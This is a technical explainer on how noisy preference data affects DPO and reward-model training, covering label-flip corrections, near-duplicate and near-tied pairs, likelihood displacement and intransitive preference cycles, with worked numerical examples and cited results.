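Win rates also depend on the opponent. When Liang and colleagues randomly flipped 40 per cent of the labels in UltraFeedback, the win rate of a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with DPO fell only from 90.6 to 82.7 per cent against an old OpenAI model. On summarisation, flipping the same share of labels lowered the win rate against the dataset's own chosen summaries from 63.0 to 49.6 per cent.

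Experiments like this one add flips to labels that already contain errors, and the factors multiply. If 20 per cent of the original labels were wrong, flipping 40 per cent of all labels at random leaves a signal of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, equivalent to a total flip rate of 44 per cent.

### Correcting the loss

A developer who knows the random flip rate can undo its effect on the average loss. Write ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) for the ordinary loss. Robust DPO, or rDPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, replaces it with

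[(1 − e) × ℓ(m) − e × ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2e).

Averaging this over whether the label was flipped cancels the ℓ(−m) terms and leaves ℓ(m), the loss on the clean label. The corrected loss also starts at ln 2, since ℓ(m) and ℓ(−m) both equal ln 2 when the margin is zero.

Xu and colleagues explain that the correction changes the gradient weight from σ(−m) to σ(−m) + e/(1 − 2e). At the first step the weight is 0.5 without the correction, 2.5 with e = 0.4, 5 with e = 0.45 and 25 with e = 0.49. Right and wrong labels get the same extra weight, so the spread of the gradients grows as fast as their average. The correction removes the bias in the loss but doesn't reduce the number of pairs needed. At e = 0.5 the correction divides by zero, and the labels contain no signal to recover.

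The extra weight also does not shrink as a pair's margin grows, so the pair's weight in the gradient is always at least e/(1 − 2e). The loss on a single pair has no minimum, so a model that can memorise labels can lower it indefinitely.

Setting e too high causes the same problem even when the loss is averaged over flips. If the true rate is 40 per cent and the developer assumes 45, the expected loss for a pair whose true preference is certain is 1.5ℓ(m) − 0.5ℓ(−m), which falls without limit as the margin m grows. Liang and colleagues object that rDPO tolerates noise only when e exactly matches the true rate, which developers rarely know.

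Liang and colleagues' method, ROPO, adds a term σ(−m) to the DPO loss. If a fraction e of the labels are flipped, the average of this term is e + (1 − 2e)σ(−m). Flips only rescale the term and add a constant, so its minimum doesn't move and the developer doesn't need to know e. ROPO also discards pairs with high losses and generates new responses. It beat DPO in all of their tests, including by 16 points on summarisation before they flipped any labels. They took this as evidence of errors in the original data, but the gain could also come from the new responses. On UltraFeedback without added flips, the noise-tolerant loss alone did slightly worse than DPO.

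Two methods from 2026 are designed to correct individual labels. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the model's current margin to classify each label as clean, flipped or tied, and then mixes an ordinary loss, a reversed loss and one that discourages large margins. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (RW-DPO; Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each pair a reliability weight. At a weight of 1 the label is used as given, at one half it is ignored, and at 0 it is reversed. RW-DPO keeps the weight at 1 unless the model's preference clearly contradicts the label.

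Luo and colleagues compared both with older methods on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and three random seeds. They told rDPO and cDPO the true rate of added flips. A reward model judged each tuned model against DPO trained on the unflipped labels, so 50 per cent means equally good:

| Random flips added | DPO | rDPO | cDPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
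| 0% | 50.0 | – | – | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| 10% | 45.9 | 49.4 | 43.9 | 53.7 | 53.4 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 46.6 | 36.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 40.0 | 29.9 | 54.0 | 55.1 |

Conservative DPO (cDPO) did worse than no correction. It trains the model to assign each label a probability of 1 − e instead of 1. When the labels contain flips at rate e, this shrinks the signal a second time, to (1 − 2e)² of its clean value. At 30 per cent flips, cDPO leaves 0.16 of the clean signal, compared with 0.4 without it.

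PLC-DPO and RW-DPO held their win rates as the flips increased, but probably not by finding the flipped labels. At the three flip rates, 10, 20 and 30 per cent of PLC-DPO's correction fell on flipped pairs, exactly what spreading it at random would give. RW-DPO did better, with 26 to 51 per cent, but detected fewer than a third of the flips. Both methods also beat DPO without added flips, and accuracy on clean preferences fell slightly under both. Some of the gain in win rate therefore probably comes from a change in training that has little to do with flipped labels.

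Cho and colleagues report better detection. With 20 per cent of labels corrupted, PLC-DPO's flip score ranked a corrupted pair above an uncorrupted one about 73 per cent of the time. The difference could be due to the model used or the choice of pairs to flip.

Having only one label per pair limits what any such method can do. Luo and colleagues consider an ideal detector that is given the true score difference d and starts with even odds that the label is flipped. It errs with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)), which is 12 per cent for a difference of 2 and 38 per cent for a difference of 0.5. Finding every flip in a dataset of n pairs requires differences of order log n, or about 10 for 20,000 pairs. Heavier noise makes detection even harder because the detection model learns from the same labels. Qu and colleagues trained a small network to weight pairs by their apparent reliability. On dialogue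 data with 20 per cent flips, it gave unflipped pairs an average weight of 0.54 and flipped pairs 0.39. With 40 per cent flips, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50.

### Labels with no preference behind them

All of these corrections assume that a true preference exists. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some annotations don't reflect one. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and often answer differently when asked again. Annotators may do the same with unfamiliar or value-laden prompts.

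When there is no preference, p = 1/2 in the formula for q, and the label is a coin flip whatever the value of e. Replacing a random share s of the labels with coin flips has the same effect as a flip rate of s/2, so a flip rate of 40 per cent is equivalent to 80 per cent of the labels being coin flips. Coin flips do less harm if they fall on pairs that the model can distinguish from the others, such as replies to greetings, because it can keep its margins near zero on those pairs and learn from the rest. With 80 per cent coin flips, the best possible loss is then 0.555 instead of 0.673.

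A single label isn't enough to tell a coin flip from an accidental reversal of a firm preference. With repeated labels of the same pair, the majority settles on a winner if the preference is firm, but the split stays near 50–50 if the labels are coin flips.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgments in two datasets of human ratings. In PRISM, they found 683 cases where the same annotator had rated two near-identical exchanges, and the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20 per cent of them. In PluriHarms, which collects ratings of how harmful prompts are, the figure was 36 per cent. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

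The evidence shows that ratings are unstable, but it doesn't show how many preference labels are random. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 57 per cent of one set of cases as having no preference behind them, but that set contained only 44 cases, all chosen because the ratings disagreed. They also studied ratings on a scale, not choices between two responses, and an annotator whose ratings drift by 20 points from one day to the next may still pick the same response every time. They accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

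In PluriHarms, the more consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent ones did, and removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Errors that mostly go in one direction don't average out as random errors do. Part of the link could come from the scale, since an annotator who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent by 15 points. No one has tested whether removing inconsistent annotators produces better reward models.

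There is better evidence that labelling tied pairs as preferences damages training when such pairs are common. When Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30 per cent of UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores, PLC-DPO's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. But PLC-DPO barely distinguished ties from clear preferences in human data. Its average tie weight was 0.08 on pairs where annotators were unanimous and 0.10 on pairs where most of them had called a tie.

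### When noise alone can stall a run

With unlimited data, random label flips cause a true stall only when the flip rate is exactly 50 per cent. Labels that don't reflect a preference cause one only if they make up the whole dataset. Labels from two groups of annotators with opposite preferences can also cancel out, even if nobody has made a mistake.

Below those limits, noise can still hide the signal when preferences are weak. If careful annotators would choose the better response 60 per cent of the time, a flip rate of 40 per cent lowers that to 52 per cent, and the training log would look the same as in a stall.

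With a limited dataset, the model can actually fail to learn, not just appear to. At e = 0.45, 60,000 pairs carry about as much signal as 600 clean ones. If the model needs several thousand clean pairs to learn the preference, one epoch on this dataset will leave it close to chance. More labels with the same noise rate would eventually help, although at e = 0.5 no number of them would. More epochs are no substitute for more labels, because the model may lower its training loss by memorising the flipped ones.

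Ordinary levels of noise don't explain a flat loss when preferences are clear and data are plentiful. At a flip rate of 30 per cent, a well-fitted model would reach a loss of about 0.61, a drop that is easy to see on a chart. At 40 per cent the drop is easy to miss, but a few dozen carefully relabelled held-out pairs would be enough to tell the model from one at chance. A model that has learned the preference almost perfectly would score about 60 per cent on the noisy labels and close to 100 per cent on the clean ones.

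## Near-duplicate and near-tied pairs

Even without mistakes by the annotators, some pairs teach the model little because the two responses are too alike. Responses can be alike in four ways, which affect training differently:

| Type of pair | Example | Gradient at the first step | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical responses | "Female." twice | Zero | Meaningless |
| Nearly identical text | Two sums that differ in one digit | Comes only from the first difference onwards | Can be certain |
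| Similar internal representations | Two refusals in different words | Can lower the probability of both | Clear or arbitrary |
| Near-tie | Two different but equally good poems | As large as for other pairs | Close to a coin flip |

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports the first example from UltraFeedback, along with a pair in which both responses say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler and only one adds that Dan is the protagonist. A pair can also be alike in more than one way, as when two refusals are hard for the model to tell apart and also equally good.

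### What cancels in the gradient

The DPO gradient for a pair contains the difference ∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected). If the responses are identical, the two terms cancel. The margin is also zero at every step, whatever the model learns from other pairs, so the pair's loss stays at ln 2. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, makes the cancellation inexact. Identical pairs can come from the original data or from truncation, when the responses differ only after the cut.

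A few identical pairs do little harm. If they make up 10 per cent of the data, the loss on that tenth stays at 0.693, and a trainer that counts a pair as correct only when its margin is strictly positive will never report more than 90 per cent accuracy. Identical pairs would have to make up nearly all of the data to stall a run.

For nearly identical responses, the cancellation happens token by token. Each token's term in the log-probability depends only on that token and the text before it, so the terms are the same function of the parameters in both responses until the responses diverge, and their gradients cancel exactly. Tokens after the first difference don't cancel exactly even when they match, because the model predicts them from different contexts.

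Where the chosen and rejected responses first differ, the model scores two tokens in the same context. It gives every possible token a raw score, or logit, and turns the logits into probabilities π. For the chosen token a, the derivative of log π(a) with respect to the logit of token j is 1 − π(j) if j is a, and −π(j) otherwise. Subtracting the same expression for the rejected token b cancels every π(j), leaving +1 for the chosen token, −1 for the rejected one and 0 for the rest of the vocabulary. The gradient on the logits at this position is therefore equally large whether the rest of the two responses is identical or completely different.

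### Two answers that differ in one digit

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?", the chosen response is "17 × 24 = 408." and the rejected response is "17 × 24 = 406." Assume each digit is one token, and the starting model gives "8" a probability of 30 per cent and "6" 50 per cent.

| Part of the response | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Effect on the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
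| "17 × 24 = 40" | −3.000 | −3.000 | Cancels exactly |
| "8" or "6" | −1.204 | −0.693 | Raises "8", lowers "6" |
| Full stop and end of response | −0.020 | −0.020 | Nearly cancels |
| Total | −4.224 | −3.713 | |

If a training step raises the logit of "8" by 0.5 and lowers that of "6" by 0.5, their probabilities become 49.6 and 30.4 per cent, which makes "8", the right answer, the more likely of the two. The difference between their log-probabilities has changed by 1 nat, so at β = 0.1 the margin is 0.1 and the loss is 0.644.

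A near-duplicate pair can be an unusually clean training example. When a single token makes one answer right and the other wrong, the label is certain and the gradient acts almost entirely on that token. Two unrelated essays would produce a gradient with hundreds of terms, most of them from differences in wording unrelated to quality.

Training on near-duplicate pairs may also be slow. In Kruzhilov's approximation, the change in the margin is proportional to the squared length of the gradient difference, and a pair with only one differing token contributes fewer terms to that length. In the earlier example, a length of 250 moved the unscaled margin by 0.625 nats in one step. A length of 25 would move it by only 0.00625 nats, and the loss would fall by only 0.0003. A run on such pairs could look stalled when it only needs more steps or a higher learning rate. Optimisers that rescale each parameter's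 step partly compensate for this.

In a reward model, the gradient for the scoring head is the difference between the network's internal states at the ends of the two responses. If those states are almost identical for 408 and 406, this gradient is small, and the earlier layers must first learn to represent the two numbers differently.

Small reward models seem to have more trouble than large ones telling similar responses apart. Shen and colleagues used a small sentence-embedding model to turn each response into a vector, then measured the cosine similarity of the two responses in each pair. They called pairs with a similarity below 0.8 "high information" and trained reward models on either these pairs or a random sample of the same size. The 350-million-parameter model was often more accurate when trained on the dissimilar pairs, but the choice made little difference for models with a billion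 parameters or more.

The experiment probably understates the effect of similarity, because the random samples also contained dissimilar pairs and nobody trained a model on the similar pairs alone. HH-RLHF has many more similar pairs than UltraFeedback, so the contrast between the two kinds of sample should also vary by dataset. The embedding model wasn't the model in training, so a pair may have been similar in one model's representations and quite different in the other's.

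### Near-ties

Near-tied pairs have unreliable labels. The two responses may have almost no text in common, so the gradient can be large, but its direction depends on which response the annotator happened to pick. Over many pairs, most of these gradients cancel, as they do when labels are flipped at random. If the label is right 55 percent of the time, only a tenth of the signal is left.

*Llama 2*, Meta's 2023 report on its chat models, shows how accuracy falls as preferences weaken. Annotators not only chose a response but also said how much better it was. *Llama 2* (2023) gives the accuracy of two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness, on held-out pairs from their own domains:

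| Stated strength | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
| All pairs | 64.5% | 63.2% |

The averages over all pairs are lower than the unweighted means of the four categories (72.9 and 66.0 per cent), so the weaker preferences must be overrepresented. A reward model with disappointing overall accuracy may still do well on pairs where one response is clearly better. But a strong preference doesn't guarantee high accuracy. The safety model scored only 64.6 per cent on helpfulness pairs that annotators had called significantly better.

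Low accuracy on weak preferences could mean that the labels are close to random or that the model misses subtle differences. Newer datasets help separate these explanations by checking whether annotators are consistent. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same response in 34 of 46 cases (74 per cent) where they had first called it much better, but in only 17 of 29 (59 per cent) where they had called it slightly better. With so few pairs, the gap could be chance. The researchers still tested their reward model only on the 291 "much better" pairs, where it reached 72.8 per cent accuracy. Existing reward models averaged 58.8 per cent on those pairs, so even strong preferences can be hard to predict when they are personal.

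In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) checked whether one annotator's choice matched the others' on HelpSteer3, a larger dataset with several annotators per pair. The choices matched in 96.4 per cent of cases when the stated preference was weak and in every case when it was stronger. These figures are so high because the check included only pairs on which all the other annotators agreed, which excludes most near-ties.

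Weak preferences may also depend on things other than the responses. NVIDIA's annotators for HelpSteer2 had to pick one response, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that the order of the responses influenced them most when they called one slightly better. That order isn't part of the model's input, so these labels are effectively random to the model. It would be worse if annotators settled near-ties by length, because the model could learn to do the same.

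Forcing annotators to choose also makes their preferences look weaker than they are, as *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues. Suppose 40 per cent of annotators prefer A, 10 per cent prefer B and half see no difference. Among those with a preference, A wins by four to one, a margin of log 4 = 1.39. If the rest have to choose and do so at random, A gets 65 per cent of the labels and the margin shrinks to 0.62.

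Annotators sometimes split because they have strong opposing preferences, rather than because the responses are nearly tied. In 11 per cent of examples in MultiPref, another dataset with several annotators per pair, and 15 per cent in HelpSteer2, some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predicted similar score differences for these pairs and for pairs where annotators agreed. If reward models can't distinguish contested pairs, they can't give them smaller margins.

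### Can near-ties alone stall a run?

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, with the data in a different order each time, and measured each pair's strength by its average margin across the models. They sorted the pairs by strength, divided them into tenths and trained a new reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the third and fourth tenths from the bottom, where the average margin was around zero, scored about 50 per cent on validation pairs. Those trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than chance, and reversing the labels in those tenths helped. Most of the models trained on stronger pairs were useful.

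In one pair with an average margin of 0.0027, the user wanted help with a running routine. The chosen response asked what kind of running the user was interested in, and the rejected one asked what kind of program they were looking for.

The sorting is partly circular because the ten models were trained on the same pairs they sorted. An average margin near zero could mean that the two responses were nearly tied, or that all ten models had failed to learn a real preference. On validation pairs with margins near zero, GPT-4's labels matched the original labels only 54.4 per cent of the time, compared with 95.6 per cent for the 500 strongest pairs. This suggests that most of the weak pairs contained little to learn.

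Ordinary datasets mix near-ties with clearer pairs, so removing the near-ties usually gives a modest improvement. *Clear Preferences Leave Traces* (2025) filtered UltraFeedback by how far apart the reference model's probabilities for the two responses were, which raised scores on MT-Bench, a benchmark graded by GPT-4, by 0.1 to 0.4 points. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a 125-million-parameter model labelled the pairs used to train a 1.3-billion-parameter one. Training on the 30 per cent of pairs it labelled most confidently gave an average accuracy of 70.0 per cent, as measured by a separate reward model, compared with 66.7 per cent when training on all of its labels. Selecting confident labels removes errors as well as near-ties, so the gain can't be credited to either alone.

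It's less clear that annotators' own ratings of preference strength are a good filter. *ResponseRank* (2025) used different measures of strength to train reward models on MultiPref, where each pair has four annotations. Using agreement between annotators as the measure raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points. Using their stated strength raised it by 0.6, which was within the noise over 30 runs.

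### Copies of a pair with opposite labels

A dataset with several annotations per pair may contain the same pair more than once, with different winners. Suppose that a copies favour response A and b copies favour response B. If m is A's score minus B's, their total loss is

−a log σ(m) − b log σ(−m).

Setting the slope to zero gives σ(m) = a/(a + b), so the best margin is the log-odds of the label counts, m = log(a/b).

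| Labels for A and B | Best margin | Change in relative log-probability at β = 0.1 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 nats | 0.693 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.69 | 6.9 nats | 0.637 |
| 3 and 1 | 1.10 | 11.0 nats | 0.562 |
| 9 and 1 | 2.20 | 22.0 nats | 0.325 |
| 1 and 0 | No finite value | No limit | Approaches 0 |

When the counts are equal, the model can do no better than stay where it started. If both copies are in the first batch, their gradients cancel exactly. If they are in separate batches, one update pushes the margin up and a later one pushes it back down.

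*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version for responses that appear in many pairs. A gradient step raises a response's probability if the response wins more often in the data than the current model predicts, and lowers it if the response wins less often. At the start of DPO, the model predicts 50 per cent for every comparison, so the first step doesn't change the probability of a response that won half of its comparisons. The proof assumes that each response can change without affecting the others.

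Removing duplicates carelessly can make matters worse. When the labels on copies of a pair split three to one, the best margin is 1.10. Keeping only one copy leaves the best margin with no upper limit, and a copy chosen at random has the minority label a quarter of the time. Keeping all the copies, or training on the vote share, preserves the vote split.

### When both probabilities fall

When the model represents the two responses in a pair similarly, training can cause a different failure, called likelihood displacement. The loss falls as it should, but the probability of the chosen response also falls, though by less than that of the rejected response.

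The first-order effect of one step shows how this can happen. Write u for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, v for that of the rejected one, and k for ηβσ(−m), the step size. After one step of plain gradient descent on the pair:

- the chosen log-probability changes by about k(|u|² − u·v)
- the rejected log-probability changes by about k(u·v − |v|²)
- the difference between them grows by about k|u − v|²

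The difference can only grow, but the chosen response becomes less likely whenever u·v is greater than |u|². This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be longer. For example, with |u|² = 1, u·v = 1.5 and |v|² = 4, the chosen log-probability falls by 0.5k and the rejected one by 2.5k.

The lost probability has to go to some other response. Consider a model that represents agreement as a single number and has three possible answers, with output weights of +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Raising the number by 1 changes each answer's logit by its weight. To prefer "No" to "Never", the model can raise the number, because "Never" then loses more than "No". But this also helps "Yes":

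| Answer | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 70% | −1 | 31.6% |
| Never (rejected) | 10% | −2 | 1.7% |
| Yes | 20% | +1 | 66.7% |

At β = 0.1, the loss on this pair falls from 0.693 to 0.644, as in the one-digit example, but the model now usually gives the opposite of the chosen answer.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained three models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on one prompt at a time with one-token responses. The chosen token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every run. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and forms of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained most. Such shifts can be harmless, as when Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", moved probability from "Yes" to variants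 such as "yes".

In a stall, the chosen and rejected scores both stay near zero, whereas in displacement they both become negative while the margin between them grows. The loss and reward accuracy look normal during displacement, and developers can't detect it from the margin alone, so they need to plot the two scores separately.

### Which pairs cause displacement

Pal and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that displacement comes from pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that a few insertions, deletions or substitutions turn one response into the other. Razin and colleagues propose a measure based on the model's representations instead, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. A hidden embedding is the vector from which the model predicts the next token. If C is the sum of these vectors along the chosen response and R the sum along the rejected one, then

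CHES = C·R − |C|².

The CHES score has the same form as the condition for displacement above, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. Identical responses score zero. A pair scores higher if the rejected response's summed embedding points in the same direction as the chosen one's but is larger, often because the response is longer. CHES therefore doesn't measure how similar the wording is. It also can't explain the one-token experiments, where C and R are always equal and the score is always zero. In those experiments, the tokens' output weights determine the outcome, as in the "Yes" example.

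To compare the measures, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, by edit distance and by the similarity of the final hidden embeddings. They then trained models with DPO on sets of 512 pairs from five points in each ranking. Training on sets with low CHES scores raised the chosen responses' log-probability, but the change consistently became more negative as the score increased. Edit distance and embedding similarity barely predicted the change, and the chosen responses became more likely in most of the sets selected by those measures. The test used ordinary chat data, however, so edit distance could still matter in a dataset of mathematical solutions that differ by one step.

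The most serious damage appeared in an experiment that trained models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and refusals counted as better. The models were already fairly safe, so for more than 70 per cent of prompts both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. DPO lowered the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Choosing between the two refusals at random gave similar results. Near-tied pairs can therefore do harm even when their labels are random, because lowering the probability of either refusal can make refusing in general less likely.

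Training only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the chosen response also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less.

### Later explanations and remedies

Later researchers mostly agree that similarity contributes to displacement, but *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that they have measured similarity in different ways. Kim and colleagues found that one step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one, while a step on a whole dataset lowered the probability of many chosen responses. They attribute this partly to overlap in meaning between responses from different pairs. Razin and colleagues' experiments show that a single pair can be enough to cause displacement if training continues on it.

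Yang, Jiang and colleagues measured the overlap between gradients directly. In 71.4 per cent of UltraFeedback test pairs, u·v was positive, so lowering the rejected response's likelihood also lowered the chosen one's. Displacement has a stricter condition, that u·v exceed |u|², so this figure is not the share of pairs with displacement. Their method, DPO-Shift, multiplies the rejected response's score by a number slightly below 1. This makes the chosen responses more likely than under DPO, but usually with smaller margins.

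*Rethinking DPO* attributes the problem to rejected responses having too much influence on the loss, and it bounds that influence. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the penalty for drifting from the reference model. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm* treats pairs with small margins separately. These methods are meant for runs whose margins are already growing, and some could make a stalled run worse. For example, DPO-Shift weakens the push on the rejected response, which slows margin growth in most pairs.

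## Intransitive preferences

A run with accurate labels and clearly different responses may still stall because the preferences are circular. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these intransitive preferences, because scoring A above B and B above C also puts A above C.

### What a single score assumes

Annotators don't always give the same answer, so statisticians define transitivity in terms of probabilities. Under the weakest common definition, weak stochastic transitivity, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time.

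- **Weak stochastic transitivity** requires that A beat C at least half the time.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity** requires that A beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C.

Any model that gives each response a single score must satisfy both. In such a model, the probability that one response beats another rises with the difference between their scores, and it is one half when the scores are equal. The conditions above then imply that A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C. The gap from A to C is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either. The probability that A beats C is therefore at least as large as either of the other two probabilities. Replacing the logistic function with another increasing function wouldn't change this.

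The Bradley-Terry model is stricter still. It makes the log-odds of a preference, log(p/(1 − p)), equal to the score difference, so log-odds add along a chain. If A beats B and B beats C, each 90 per cent of the time, both comparisons have log-odds of 2.20. A must then beat C with log-odds of 4.39, or 98.8 per cent of the time. If A beat C 95 per cent of the time, the preferences would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity but not fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

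### Balanced and partial cycles

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90 per cent of the time, and that the dataset has the same number of comparisons for each pair. The three margins along the cycle, r_A − r_B, r_B − r_C and r_C − r_A, add up to zero whatever the scores are.

The expected loss on a link with margin m is

0.9 × [−log σ(m)] + 0.1 × [−log σ(−m)].

This is the same convex (bowl-shaped) curve for all three links, so the average loss over the links is never lower than the loss at their average margin. That average margin is zero, so the average loss can't go below ln 2, and it reaches ln 2 only when all three scores are equal. A model that could give each pair its own probability would reach an average loss of 0.325.

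DPO has the same limit, because it too gives each response a single score. Write a, b and c for the gradients of the three log-probabilities. At the first step, the average gradient over the three comparisons is proportional to

0.8 × [(a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a)] = 0.

Each pair on its own would move the model, but together they cancel exactly.

Weakening one link breaks the balance. In this table, A still beats B and B still beats C 90 per cent of the time, but C's record against A varies:

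| How often C beats A | Best loss with one score per response | Best loss with a separate probability per pair | Accuracy of the ranking A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 63% |
| 75% | 0.683 | 0.404 | 68% |
| 60% | 0.652 | 0.441 | 73% |
| 30% | 0.518 | 0.420 | 83% |
| 1.2% | 0.239 | 0.239 | 93% |

At 60 per cent, the preferences still form a cycle, but the best scores are about 0.42 apart and the loss falls to about 0.65. At 30 per cent there is no cycle, although the preferences still violate strong stochastic transitivity. The Bradley-Terry model fits only the last row exactly. Balanced cycles therefore cause a stall, while partial cycles only worsen the model's fit. The 75 per cent row is a borderline case, because few people would notice a drop of 0.010 on a loss chart.

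A set of responses is balanced when each one wins exactly half of its comparisons, so balance depends on how often each pair is compared as well as on the preferences. If the dataset compared A with B twice as often as it compared the other pairs, A would win 63 per cent of its comparisons, and the lowest achievable loss would fall to 0.661 even though every link was still at 90 per cent. A run therefore stalls exactly at chance only by coincidence or when the dataset was designed to compare every pair equally often.

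Reward accuracy can be misleading here. In the balanced cycle, a model with tiny margins in the order A, B, C gets 63 per cent of the labels right, because it is right 90 per cent of the time on two links and 10 per cent on the third. Its loss is still about ln 2, because the wrong margin is as large as the two right ones combined. A model with the reverse order gets 37 per cent. Over many unrelated cycles, both orders would occur and accuracy would average about 50 per cent. But if the same cycle runs through the whole dataset, accuracy may settle well away from 50 per cent while the loss stays at 0.693.

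### Counting circular triads

In 1940, Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed measuring a judge's consistency by counting circular triads, which are sets of three items that form a cycle. The count requires a result for every pair but no model of how the judge chooses. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, give the formula for n items, where s_i is the number of others that item i beats:

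T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2.

The first term is the total number of triads. In every triad that isn't circular, exactly one item beats the other two, and the sum counts those triads by their winners. Take five responses with these results:

| Response | Beats | Wins, s | s(s − 1)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3 | 3 |
| B | C, D, E | 3 | 3 |
| C | D, E | 2 | 1 |
| D | E | 1 | 0 |
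| E | A | 1 | 0 |

Seven of the ten triads have a clear winner, and the other three are circular. The largest possible number of circular triads among n items is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even, so the maximum here is five. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency is one minus the number of circular triads divided by this maximum, or 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. A coefficient of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means as many circular triads as possible.

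A coefficient of 0.4 seems low for these results, which follow the order A, B, C, D, E except that E beat A. That one upset created all three circular triads, and a single flipped label could have caused it. If the flip had been between D and E instead, the two would have swapped places and the coefficient would have been 1. A flipped label therefore adds many circular triads when the two items are far apart in the ranking, and none when they are adjacent.

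The coefficient also needs a baseline. If coin flips decide every comparison, a quarter of all triads are circular on average, so the average coefficient is 0.5 for four or five responses but close to 0 for a hundred. Allowing ties also changes the scale. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows that the maximum number of circular or otherwise inconsistent triads among four items then rises from two to four.

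The share of circular triads is easier to interpret than the coefficient. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds around any loop add up to zero, so a triad is equally likely to be circular in either direction. Each direction has a probability of at most 1/8, reached when the scores are equal, so the expected share is at most one quarter. A share clearly above that is evidence of real cycles, even if each pair has only one label. In the balanced 90 per cent cycle, the share would be 73 per cent.

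Labels can be consistent without being informative. Pokharel and colleagues describe a judge that draws a random ranking and then labels every comparison to match it. Its coefficient is always 1, but a second run would give an unrelated ranking. They also describe a judge whose preferences form a fixed cycle. Its repeated labels would agree perfectly, but a reward model could still be unable to learn from them.

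### Splitting preferences into a ranking and a cycle

Counting triads doesn't account for how strong each preference is. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) introduced a method that does, the Hodge decomposition. It starts with a number for each comparison, such as the log-odds, and uses least squares to give each item a score so that the differences between scores are as close as possible to those numbers. These differences are the ranking part, and what is left of the original numbers after subtracting them is the cyclic part.

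For the cycle with one link weakened to 60 per cent, the decomposition gives:

| Comparison | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.20 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| B over C | 2.20 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| C over A | 0.41 | −1.19 | 1.60 |

The ranking part puts A above B and B above C, and the cyclic part is equally strong on all three links. The cyclic part accounts for 78 per cent of the preferences' sum of squares, compared with 100 per cent in the balanced cycle.

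When some pairs are missing, the remainder can contain both a locally cyclic part, made of loops of three responses, and a harmonic part, made of longer loops that don't break down into fully compared triads. For example, suppose annotators compare only A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, and each response beats the next. No triad is complete, so a triad count finds no inconsistency, but the best-fitting scores are all equal and the whole pattern is in the harmonic part.

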